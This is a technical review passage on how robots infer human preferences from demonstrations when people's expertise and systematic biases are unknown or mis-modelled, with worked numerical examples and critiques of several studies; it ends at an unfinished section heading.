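The joint robot's finite list included the true combination, so the probability of every other combination shrank exponentially as drives accumulated. This brought the joint robot's error close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio.

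To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each drive multiplies the odds favoring the true weights over the only serious alternative by 1.26. After 20 drives the odds are about 100 to 1, and the joint robot's average weights differ from the true ones by about 1% of the gap between the two candidates. A robot that has settled on the wrong candidate is off by the whole gap, about 100 times as much. After 40 drives the odds are about 10,000 to 1, and the second robot's error is about 10,000 times the joint robot's, although the second robot is no more wrong than before.

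The wrong temperatures were also far off, because they always came from a different expertise group than the driver's. There are twelve ways to pair temperatures from different groups. The mildest pairs 1 with 5, the most extreme pairs 0.01 with 10, and in half of them one temperature is at least 50 times the other. The result therefore applies to robots that mistake one level of expertise for another, such as an expert for a novice. Temperatures within a group, such as 0.5 and 1, were never confused in this condition, so the result doesn't show what happens when a robot is wrong by a factor of two.

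The average also doesn't isolate the most common assumption in practice, that every demonstrator is an expert. Of the 24 possible ways to mistake one kind of person for another, the robot treats a less skilled person as an expert in only 8. In the other 16, it underestimates the person or takes a novice for someone of medium skill. So we can't tell from a single average over all 24 errors whether it is worse to overestimate people or to underestimate them.

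The results show that assuming the wrong expertise is much worse than estimating it, but they don't show whether the fixed-expertise robot learned anything useful from the drives. A fourth condition, with a robot that ignored the drives and kept its prior, would have helped answer that.

### When the person is not on the list

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also tested joint inference on people whose true combination was missing from the hypothesis set. The soft-value difference was about six times larger than when the set included the true combination, and the error in the estimated temperature was about three times larger.

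This is the more realistic test, because a short list can't cover many kinds of people. If weights can't be negative and only come in steps of a quarter, there are 70 ways to divide a total of 1 among five features. In steps of a tenth, there are 1,001. A list of 20 will almost never contain a real person's weights, so we should expect the larger errors from a robot that uses such a list.

If both ratios have roughly the same baseline, the fixed-expertise robot's error was about 17 times that of a joint robot whose list lacked the true combination. This comparison may understate or overstate the joint robot's advantage, because we can't tell from these two ratios how the fixed-expertise robot would have performed with the same gap in its list. But 17 is probably a better guide than 100 to how much a designer would gain by estimating expertise, and that gain is still large.

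### Searching instead of listing

The study's other method treats weights and temperature as continuous instead of choosing them from a list. It uses sampling-based optimisation to look for the combination that makes the observed drives most probable. In each of many trials, the robot draws a combination, computes the values and move probabilities as before, and uses them to calculate the probability of the observed drives.

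The advantage of the search is that it can reach any combination of weights and temperature, including those between the entries of a list, without trying them all. A list with weights in steps of a tenth needs 6,006 entries for five features and six temperatures, and more than half a million for ten features at the same six temperatures. However, the robot must solve the planning problem again for each trial of the search, while a short list needs only 30 to 120 solutions per map, which the robot can store and reuse for the next driver.

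The list gives a probability for every candidate, so the robot can tell when two explanations are about equally good. The search returns only the best explanation, which can be misleading when there are few drives. For example, a careful driver may always choose the road, which is the better route whenever the penalty for a step in the zone is more than 1.5 times the penalty for an ordinary step. All weights above that threshold explain the drives almost perfectly if the temperature is low enough, so the search may return any of them. Unless a prior holds it back, the search will also push the temperature towards the lowest value allowed, because a person who has made no visible mistakes yet is best explained as one who never makes any.

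Fixing the size of the weights also matters more in a search than with a list. In a continuous space without a size constraint, a change in the weights can always offset a change in temperature, whereas on a list this is possible only if the list happens to contain suitable combinations.

### Six real drivers

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues then applied their approach to recordings of six people driving a robot by remote control. The recordings came from *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, a study by Blidaru, Smith and Kulić of how untrained users specify what a robot should do. Such users may restrict a robot to make it more predictable, even if this slows it down, so there is no reason to expect them all to want the shortest route.

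For most of these users, the estimates fit how they had driven. The exception was the user from the first section who drove fairly well but received a low expertise estimate. The same ambiguity misled the fixed-preferences robot, but here the robot could consider both explanations and couldn't tell from the drive which was right.

The reported estimates are also inconsistent with the text, which describes a group of users as having temperatures below 0.7 but gives values for them between 0.87 and 1.0. Those values correspond to medium skill on the simulated scale. By the formula above, however, a driver who makes no mistakes can get an estimate of 0.91 if the robot's weights match only three quarters of their choices. These users may have driven imperfectly, or none of the weights the robot considered may have described what they wanted.

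The results from the six drivers show that the method can produce plausible estimates from real data, but they are not evidence for the factor of a hundred, which comes entirely from simulation.

### One person's preference as another's bias

Joint estimation as described so far treats each person separately and assumes that whatever they want is correct for them. A robot that learns one task from many people may need a different assumption. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) describe demonstrators as suboptimal because their actions vary at random and the reward they pursue may be biased. Their method, IRLEED, estimates both the randomness and the bias from the demonstrations, without prior information about who is skilled. They tested it on simulated and human data.

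In the warehouse study, a driver who keeps taking the long way round can be an expert with a strong preference for roads. A robot that assumes all drivers are attempting the same task can instead treat this habit as a bias to correct for. The drives alone can't determine which interpretation is right, so the designer has to decide whether the robot should learn what this driver wants or how the task ought to be done.

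## Why does a wrong expertise assumption distort the inferred preferences?

In the warehouse tests, a wrong assumption about expertise made the inferred weights a hundred times worse, as measured by the soft-value difference. A single choice that a driver faces repeatedly is enough to show where that error comes from, whereas a whole map involves too many choices at once.

### One choice, many times

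Suppose a zone to avoid lies between the driver and the destination. Crossing it carries a penalty w, and the detour around it carries a penalty of 1. The robot is given the detour's penalty and has to infer w. The true value of w is 3, so the detour is better by d = 2. A noisy-rational driver takes the detour with odds of exp(βd) to 1, or on 88% of trips when β = 1.

After many trips the robot knows this percentage accurately. But to get from the percentage to a penalty it needs a rationality coefficient, and the one it assumes, β̃, may differ from the driver's. It looks for the gap d̂ that would produce the same odds:

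β̃d̂ = βd, so d̂ = (β/β̃)d.

Adding the cost of the detour gives the inferred penalty:

| Assumed β̃ | Inferred gap | Inferred zone penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With β̃ = 10, the robot assumes the driver is an expert, and an expert who strongly disliked the zone would almost never enter it. This driver enters it on 12% of trips, so the robot concludes that the driver finds crossing only slightly worse than the detour. With β̃ = 0.1, the robot expects almost random driving, so it takes the driver's choice of the detour on 88% of trips as evidence of a very strong dislike of the zone.

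All five estimates make the detour the better route, so on this map the robot drives as the person would like. On other maps, the errors can make it choose the wrong route. If a detour subtracts 2 points, the person still wants it, but the robot that inferred 1.2 crosses the zone and scores 1 point less than it would have by going around. If a detour subtracts 10 points, the person would rather cross, but the robot that inferred 21 goes around and scores 7 points less than it would have by crossing.

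A wrong β̃ distorts the preferences here because the known cost of the detour fixes the size of the weights. If the robot had to infer that cost too, and nothing else fixed their size, a wrong β̃ would only rescale the weights, to 0.3 and 0.1 with β̃ = 10 or to 30 and 10 with β̃ = 0.1, and the robot would still choose the right routes. In practice, a known cost, a prior or a rule that the weights add up to 1 usually fixes their size, so a wrong β̃ does distort the preferences.

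Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used that last rule, which makes the true weights here 0.75 for the zone and 0.25 for the detour, a gap of 0.5. A robot that overestimates β tenfold needs a gap of only 0.05 to explain the driver's choices, so it infers weights of 0.525 and 0.475 and concludes that the driver is almost indifferent. A robot that underestimates β tenfold would need a gap of 5, but the rule allows at most 1, so the robot puts all the weight on the zone.

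### Why more trips don't help

More trips make the observed percentage more accurate, but they don't change the conversion from percentage to penalty. With β̃ = 10, going from 100 trips to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.03 to 0.003, but the estimated penalty stays at 1.2 when the true penalty is 3.

In general, as choices accumulate, the average log-likelihood of each hypothesis approaches a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how the person acts and how the hypothesis predicts they would act. The robot therefore infers the objective with the smallest divergence. This is the true objective if the human model is correct; otherwise, it is the objective whose predicted behavior under the wrong assumption is closest to the person's actual behavior.

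For the repeated choice the imitation is perfect. A penalty of 1.2 with β̃ = 10 predicts the detour on exactly 88% of trips, so nothing in the data could alert the robot to its mistake. More varied choices could. Suppose the driver meets detours costing 1, 2 and 4 equally often. The best-fitting penalty is now 2.2 for β̃ = 10 and about 7.5 for β̃ = 0.1, and neither fits well:

| Cost of detour | Driver takes it | Prediction with β̃ = 10, w = 2.2 | Prediction with β̃ = 0.1, w = 7.5 |
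|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 63% |
| 4 | 27% | 0% | 59% |

Only β = 1 with a penalty of 3 reproduces all three percentages. Joint estimation can work because a robot that estimates both values would find this combination from these trips. A robot with a fixed β̃ cannot correct that value when its predictions don't match the percentages.

The estimates also changed, from 1.2 to 2.2 and from 21 to 7.5, although the driver's preferences and expertise stayed the same. With a wrong β̃, the inferred objective depends on which choices the person faced. Two robots that watch the same person in different parts of the warehouse can therefore each confidently infer a different objective.

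### Why a slip counts for more than a good choice

Researchers who have compared the two mistakes in simulation recommend erring toward underestimating expertise, even though that mistake produces the larger error in the first table. Underestimating gives an estimate of 21, which is off by 18, while overestimating gives 1.2, which is off by only 1.8. The recommendation makes sense partly because the robot needs many trips to reach an estimate of 21, and can reach it only if its hypothesis set extends that far. With only a handful of demonstrations, how much each action shifts the robot's beliefs matters more.

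Suppose a person chooses between two actions and picks the one that is worse by 0.3 under some hypothesis about their preferences. With β̃ = 100, that single choice lowers the hypothesis's log-likelihood by about 30, which divides its probability by roughly ten trillion relative to a hypothesis that predicted the action. With β̃ = 0.1, the chosen action still has a 49% chance under the hypothesis, so the robot's beliefs barely change.

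Correct actions don't make up for this. Suppose the only alternative to the true hypothesis is that the person doesn't care either way. With β̃ = 100, each correct action doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis, which predicts that action with near certainty, while the alternative gives it a 50% chance. One slip divides the odds by about five trillion, so it takes more than 42 correct actions to cancel it. A driver who slips on 3% of such choices will therefore end up looking indifferent. With β̃ = 0.1, a correct action raises the odds by 1.5% and a slip lowers them by 1.5%, so whichever is more common determines the result.

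The same arithmetic applies to the driver with the true penalty of 3. Over five typical trips, a robot with β̃ = 10 shifts the odds away from the true penalty and towards 1.2 by a factor of about 24,000, while a robot with β̃ = 0.1 shifts them away from the true penalty and towards 21 by a factor of only 3.6.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general version. If a person's choice falls short of the best available one by Δ under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β̃Δ), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the assumed rationality β̃ rises. They also argue that the robot becomes more confident as β̃ grows. It keeps its prior at β̃ = 0 and, as β̃ goes to infinity, discards every reward under which the observed choice was not the best.

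They argue that a low β̃ does no harm when the person is perfect, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̃. This claim is too strong. For any finite β̃ above zero, a driver always taking the detour is more probable under a penalty of 21 than under the true penalty of 3. Still, the true reward always gives a perfect driver's choice at least the probability of a random pick. With two options, a perfect choice can therefore favor a wrong reward over the true one by at most a factor of two, while a mistake has no such limit when β̃ is high.

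### Default, fitted and true rationality

Researchers often leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether these choices matter. Their simulated people gave feedback about a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. The objective, which the robot didn't know, assigned a reward to each of four colours. The robot considered 1,000 candidate weight vectors, all of length 1, and updated their probabilities exactly using Bayes' rule.

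The robot received one of three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers across the grid. In a comparison, they pick the better of two trajectories. In an emergency stop, they look at the robot's planned trajectory and choose where to halt it. The noisy-rational rule applies to all three, with a different choice set for each. But comparing two finished trajectories is usually easier than steering, so β need not be the same for each kind of feedback.

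In a calibration phase before the test, the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four objectives known to the robot, and the robot fitted β to this feedback. It then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown objective. Ghosal and colleagues compared this robot with one that assumed β̃ = 1 and one that was given the true β. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one.

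When the simulated people were very noisy, β̃ = 1 overestimated their expertise. In that case, the robot that fitted β had much lower regret than the default robot, which assumed β̃ = 1, and did about as well as the robot that knew β. The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. When β̃ = 1 underestimated people's expertise, all three robots did about equally well.

The underestimating robot, however, did worse than the others on squared distance between weights. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to shifts that change the reward but not the behaviour. The way they form the estimate may also contribute, because the robot averages many vectors of length 1. If its beliefs are spread out, that average is short, which squared distance penalises and regret does not.

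Differences in driving skill confound the comparison of over- and underestimation. Because the default β̃ was always 1, the robot overestimated only people who drove badly and underestimated only people who drove well, and good driving is easier to learn from under any assumption. A further test varied β̃ while keeping the same short-sighted simulated people. The default robot came closer to the other two with β̃ = 0.5 and fell further behind with β̃ = 5. This supports the claim about overestimation, but 0.5 was probably just a smaller overestimate, so the test doesn't show what happens when the robot underestimates the same people.

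Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. For people who were both short-sighted and overly drawn to the most intense rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases.

### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

For reliable people, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues expected, because a person giving a demonstration can choose from almost all possible behaviors. For unreliable people, a well-chosen comparison gave more information about the objective, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

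An example with invented numbers shows why. A drive passes two zones, and the robot has to infer whether the person is careful or hurried at each one. The person's preferences at the two zones are independent. Each zone has ten routes: a direct route, a road around the zone, and eight aimless routes. A careful person likes the road best and rates the direct route 2 points below it and the aimless routes 3 points below it. For a hurried person, the ratings of the road and the direct route are swapped. A comparison shows the person only the road and the direct route at one zone.

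An aimless route doesn't reveal whether a person is careful or hurried, since both kinds of people take it equally often. With β = 0.25, the person takes one of the two informative routes only 30% of the time, so a drive past both zones is worth 0.6 comparisons. With β = 1, the share is 74% and a drive is worth about 1.5 comparisons. With β = 5, a drive is worth two. A drive is worth exactly one comparison at about β = 0.6.

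A comparison helps by removing options that would tell the robot nothing, while a demonstration helps by covering several questions at once. Ghosal and colleagues built a toy problem with both effects, in which the robot also has to guess which question to ask. If only one question could matter, the comparison is better at every β. If several could, most comparisons are about something the person has no view on, and the better kind of feedback can depend on β.

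When the robot selects its own questions, β affects both what it asks and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by correcting β in only one step at a time. In one setting, the default β was 1 and the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The correct values mattered most for choosing the question, because they led the robot to ask for comparisons, and underestimating the reliability of the answers afterwards did little damage. In another setting, the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. There, the correct values mattered more for interpretation, because the robot mostly asked for demonstrations with either set of values, but the default greatly overstated their reliability.

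These results are evidence against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and then refining the inferred objective with comparisons. If a person steers badly, the robot may do better to skip the demonstrations.

### Seven people with arrow keys

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five objectives, shown on screen as points per tile colour. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, as the grid ran at six steps a second and anyone who didn't press a key in time kept sliding in their last direction. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four objectives and tested the robot on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

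The fitted β led to better results than β̃ = 1 with demonstrations (p = 0.02), but there was no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), since people answered those almost perfectly, leaving little noise to model. The difference was largest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five trials, so these p-values are too small if the test treated all 35 trials as independent.

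As in the simulations, the default did harm where people made many mistakes. But the procedure only works if people pursue the objective shown on the screen. Ghosal and colleagues say this kind of calibration may be difficult in other settings, and they leave open how to estimate β without it.

### The crossed test of 2026

An experimenter has to vary assumed and actual expertise independently to separate their effects, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) did in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses a neural network to approximate the robot's beliefs about the objective, so it can handle tasks as large as Atari games. They gave it the correct β in the main experiments. In a supplementary test on small grids, they picked four values of β that produced clearly different behaviour, from random to optimal, and trained the method on each kind of demonstrator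 under each of the four assumptions. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations.

Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality worked better than overestimating it. The method did best with few demonstrations when it assumed less rationality than the demonstrator had, but the correct value explained the behaviour better once there were more demonstrations.

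If the prior is right and the update exact, no wrong β̃ can beat the correct one on expected log loss. The advantage of a deliberate underestimate therefore probably comes from the approximations in the method or from the scoring, and it doesn't show that a robot that knows β should use a lower value. The score compares the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner give to the best action. In predictions like these, a wrong β̃ and a wrong reward can cancel out, as they did for the driver who took the detour on 88% of trips. The test is therefore good evidence about how well a robot can predict what people will do, but weaker evidence about how well it can infer what they want.

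For a designer who doesn't know β, the advice to err on the low side still seems right when there are few demonstrations. The case for it is weaker with plenty of data, because the robot's estimate can then reach an extreme value like 21, and because the robot has enough data to estimate β.

### Noise in other kinds of feedback

A robot can also learn from ratings, corrections and descriptions, and noise affects some of these more than others. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, mainly for walking and running robots, and added increasing amounts of noise. They measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true one. The correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons. It was more stable for descriptions, which assign a score to a group of similar situations. For demonstrations, it started lower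 and fell less.

Moderate noise sometimes improved the behaviour that a robot learned from the feedback, especially with corrections, even though it made the reward model fit worse. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise mostly flips judgements between nearly equal options, which keeps the model from inferring strong preferences from them. If so, the noise had the same effect as lowering β̃, the reliability that the robot assumed. This remains a guess, because they varied the noise but not β̃. The ranking of feedback types also depends on how they matched noise levels across types, since noise in a rating and noise in a robot's joint angles have no common unit.

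*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested a wrong assumption about noise in only one direction, with simulated people who were noisier than the robot believed. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a nearly optimal one, the score of a robot that learned only from demonstrations fell from 80 to 15 on one grid and from 95 to 10 on another. The score of a robot that learned only from comparisons fell from 59 to 47 on the first grid and from 80 to 20 on the second.

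Combining demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops protected the robot from most such errors. It kept at least 90% of its performance on both grids when it misjudged the noise in comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% and 50% when it misjudged the noise in demonstrations. This is probably largely because the robot received 64 comparisons and 64 ratings on these grids but only one demonstration. With no other demonstrations to average out the person's mistakes, the robot treated each mistake as a deliberate choice.

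The remedy is to weight each source of feedback by its reliability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to individual choices between two language model outputs, giving each choice its own β based on how reliable it is likely to be. Because β multiplies the reward difference in the choice rule, a low value reduces the influence of a doubtful choice without discarding it.

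## What if people err systematically and not just at random?

The rationality coefficient β describes how reliably people pick their better options, but not the direction of their errors. Random errors average out over many trips. But a driver who always underestimates how far the robot slides on a smooth floor will drift into the same avoid zone every time, and a robot that assumes all errors are random will infer that the driver doesn't mind entering it.

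Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. The student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But an observer who allows only for random error can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

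### Biased people built from one equation

Chan and colleagues wanted to compare many biases under the same conditions, although psychologists have described some of them mathematically and others only in words. They started from the calculation that a perfect planner uses, the Bellman update, and changed one part at a time:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Here the value of a state is what the best action brings: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. A perfect planner repeats the update until the values settle and then takes the best action everywhere. The biased people plan with an altered update:

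| Part of the update | Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noisy rationality | Use an average that favours better actions, more strongly as β grows |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise P to the power n and rescale |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply P by exp(ω(R + γV)) and rescale |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Count a gain of x as log(1 + x) and a loss of x as −c log(1 + x) |
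| Sum | Extremal bias | Replace R + γV with the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV |
| Discount | Myopic discounting | Lower γ |
| Discount | Short horizon | Stop after h updates |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | Replace R + γV with (R + V)/(1 + kV) |

Each bias has one number that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the person believes in the transition probabilities

Pₙ(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″|s,a)ⁿ,

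where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. Suppose a move on a slippery floor goes where the person intends 80% of the time and to either side 10% of the time each. A person with n = 2 believes that it succeeds 97% of the time. A person with n = 0.1 believes that it succeeds 38% of the time, hardly more often than it goes to each side (31%). So the name only fits values of n above 1, and people with lower values think they have less control than they do.

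The first two changes to the discount are different kinds of myopia. If the person starts from values of zero and stops after h updates, they ignore any reward more than h steps away. Lowering γ instead makes rewards count for less the further away they are. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value with γ = 0.99, but 0.1% with γ = 0.5.

The extremal bias comes from the finding that people often remember an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted. With α close to 1, the person looks for the route with the best single moment instead of the best total.

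### A short-sighted person on a grid

Chan and colleagues used a five-by-five grid of ice with holes and two reward cells, in addition to the 20 random decision problems from the second section. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes to one side. Falling into a hole costs 10 points. Each reward cell is worth between 0 and 4 points, which gives 25 candidate objectives. In one example, the larger reward is at the top and the smaller one is at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the smaller reward and goes there. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

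A simplified version, with invented distances and no slipping, holes or discounting, shows how large the error can get. The near reward is three steps away and worth 1, and the far reward is six steps away and worth 4. The robot knows the distances but considers every whole number from 0 to 4 for each reward, all equally likely. The person plans four steps ahead, so they go to the near cell whenever it is worth anything (and, for simplicity, never go there if it is worth nothing). The robot watches one trip to the near cell:

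| What the robot assumes | Probability of the true objective | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it keeps its prior) | 4% | 3.2 |
| Noisy-rational, β = 10 | practically 0 | 32.5 |
| Noisy-rational, β = 1 | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| Noisy-rational, β = 0.1 | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| Plans 3, 4 or 5 steps ahead | 5% | 3.0 |

A noisy-rational robot with β = 10 puts the odds against a person mistakenly choosing 1 point over 4 at about ten trillion to one, so it assigns more probability to objectives under which the trip was sensible. The robot is right by luck when the near reward really is larger. But its average log loss over the 20 objectives for which this person goes to the near cell is 7.7, because its confident mistakes outweigh its successes.

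The correct model does only slightly better than the prior here. With it, the robot can infer that the near reward is worth something, but not whether the far reward is worth more, because the person never considered the far reward.

### When it is better not to learn

Chan and colleagues found the same effect on average in their random problems. When the robot assumed a noisy-rational person with β = 10 but the person had one of the other biases, the robot sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong human model harmed inference much more than any of the biases did when the robot modelled them correctly. It also greatly harmed inference in the driving simulation.

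It is less clear how much of this damage comes from assuming the wrong type of bias, because Chan and colleagues kept β at 10. In the grid example, lowering β to 0.1 removes nearly all the harm, although it can't make the trip informative. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that fitting β removed most of the extra regret for people with two systematic biases. A robot that can calibrate β would therefore probably lose less than Chan and colleagues' comparison implies.

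They also found, more encouragingly, that in many cases a robot that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of myopia helped, whether the robot assumed a short horizon for a person who discounted too steeply or the other way round.

In the grid example, assuming a horizon of 3 or 5 instead of 4 makes no difference, because the person would still see the near reward and miss the far one. But with an assumed horizon of 6, the robot assumes the person saw both rewards and repeats its original mistake. An approximate model is good enough as long as its error doesn't change which options the person seems to have considered. Hong and colleagues derived limits on the error for myopia and for false beliefs about transitions.

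### When biased people reveal more

Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which a correctly informed robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. The advantage grew as demonstrations lengthened from 3 to 15 to 30 actions. At 30 actions, the most informative people were optimists with ω = 3.16, followed by people with n = 0.1 (who underrate their control) and noisy-rational people with β = 10. These are the best settings of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

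A robot can't distinguish between objectives that lead a rational person to behave the same way. On the icy grid, a rational person detours around a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the other reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only 5 steps ahead goes for the other reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so the robot can infer its value from their behaviour.

Whether a short-sighted or a rational person reveals more depends on what the robot already knows. In the simplified grid, if the robot knows that the far reward is worth 4, one trip by the short-sighted person reduces its log loss by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.19 for the rational person. If it knows neither reward, the rational person is slightly more informative (0.55 against 0.50), because they compare the two rewards when choosing.

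The driving task shows the same effect. A driver wants to merge into the right lane between two slower cars while maintaining speed. The robot considers four weights the driver might place on speed, and it knows how many steps ahead the driver plans. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge under all four weights, but those who plan only three or five steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

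The results match what a robot would get from observing only whether the driver overtakes. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, the robot can always narrow the candidates down to two. If only one does, the robot identifies it when it sees the driver overtake, and otherwise has three candidates left:

| Planning horizon | Measured log loss | Weights that would lead to overtaking | Log loss from that fact alone |
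|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 2 of 4 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 1 of 4 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 | none | 1.386 |

So the short-sighted drivers' advantage in this task seems to depend on a single dangerous manoeuvre. The numbers could be quite different with another set of candidate weights.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the first, so their choice reveals nothing about θ. A noisy-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which for β = 1 is 73% if θ = 1, 88% if θ = 2 and 95% if θ = 3. Someone who knows this probability exactly can calculate θ.

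The proof assumes the robot knows the person's complete policy, but a real robot has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of choices. To tell θ = 10 from θ = 11, it would have to distinguish a rate of about five mistakes per 100,000 choices from a rate of about two. The robot also has to know β. If it doesn't, the noisy person's choices reveal no more about θ than the rational person's do.

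The size of θ doesn't matter for this choice, but it can matter for others. An action that gains θ points with a 40% chance and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if θ = 2 but not if θ = 1. Chan and colleagues use gambles like this to show that a robot may need the exact value of θ to act well in a new environment.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots learn more from them. This would need tests with real people. The researchers concede that a robot would need a precise model of the bias being imitated to benefit from it, although an approximate model is often enough to do better than the noisy-rational assumption.

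### Learning false beliefs

A robot could try to learn the bias from data instead of assuming one, but it would still need some further assumption or information, because no amount of behaviour is enough by itself. Shah and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that for any reward function, some way of planning produces the observed behaviour, since a planner could behave that way regardless of the reward. A person who maximises a reward also acts exactly like one who minimises its negative.

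In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people plan almost optimally but hold false beliefs about the dynamics, that is, about what their actions lead to. In the Bellman update, only the transition probabilities are wrong. The robot first watches a person do tasks whose objectives it already knows and looks for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. It then uses these beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

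Inferring what a person believes their actions will do requires more than one known task. If the person is always heading for the same target, the belief that every action leads straight there explains anything they do. With several targets, the same set of beliefs has to explain the person's behaviour towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could actually produce from the current position, which helped when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

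In a simulated grid, an ordinary inference method could not recover the rewards of people with false beliefs when it assumed those beliefs were true, but it could when it used a learned model of their beliefs. Inferring beliefs and rewards together, with a variant of an earlier method, did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play a lunar landing game with nine possible landing sites. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did best explained their actions. A program used these inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go next, then chose the action that would really take them there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75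 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

These results show that the learned beliefs were useful for predicting a player's next move. They are weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs, because nobody could check and because the help reduced average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier for players whatever they believed. The study with people also didn't test whether the robot could infer an unknown objective.

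### Learning any bias at all

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan without specifying the type of bias. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the person will do. Once the network imitates the person's planning, the robot can take a new task and adjust the rewards until the network's predictions match the person's behaviour.

One version of the method learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The other had no known rewards and assumed that people are fairly good at what they do. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Without that initial training, it collected only 2.6% of the possible reward.

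The simulated people included an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were over- or underconfident about their moves succeeding. Each came in one version that always took the action that seemed best and another with Boltzmann noise. The scores below are the percentage of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. The last two columns are averages calculated from the paper's results for each kind of person:

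| Method | All 12 kinds | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal people | 67.0 | 87 | 47 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann people | 79.7 | 75 | 85 |
| Network learns planning from known rewards | 89.5 | 87 | 92 |
| Network learns planning without known rewards | 86.4 | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal people | 71.9 | 96 | 48 |

Learning the bias beats both fixed assumptions by at least 6.7 points on average, but most of this advantage comes from correctly assuming whether people are noisy. A robot that used the optimal assumption for people without noise and the Boltzmann assumption for the others would average 85.7. Learning the rest of the bias adds about 4 points to that with known rewards and less than 1 point without them. Nearly all of the clear gains were for noisy hyperbolic discounters.

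The network also planned imperfectly, and this hurt its results more than learning the biases helped. When people made no random errors, the exact planner did best even though it knew nothing about their biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least until such networks improved, robots would need a compromise between learning everything from data and assuming a particular bias.

Biases seemed to matter so little partly because of how the robots were scored. A robot could do well by finding the most valuable square and staying there, and many biased people eventually lead it to that square. Chan and colleagues scored the whole posterior, and their robots used exact models of the biases, so they measured how much an ideal method could gain. The two studies are compatible, because a correct model of a bias can help a lot, but in 2019 a neural network could not learn one well enough to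 achieve much of that gain.

### Attention, beliefs and corrections in recent work

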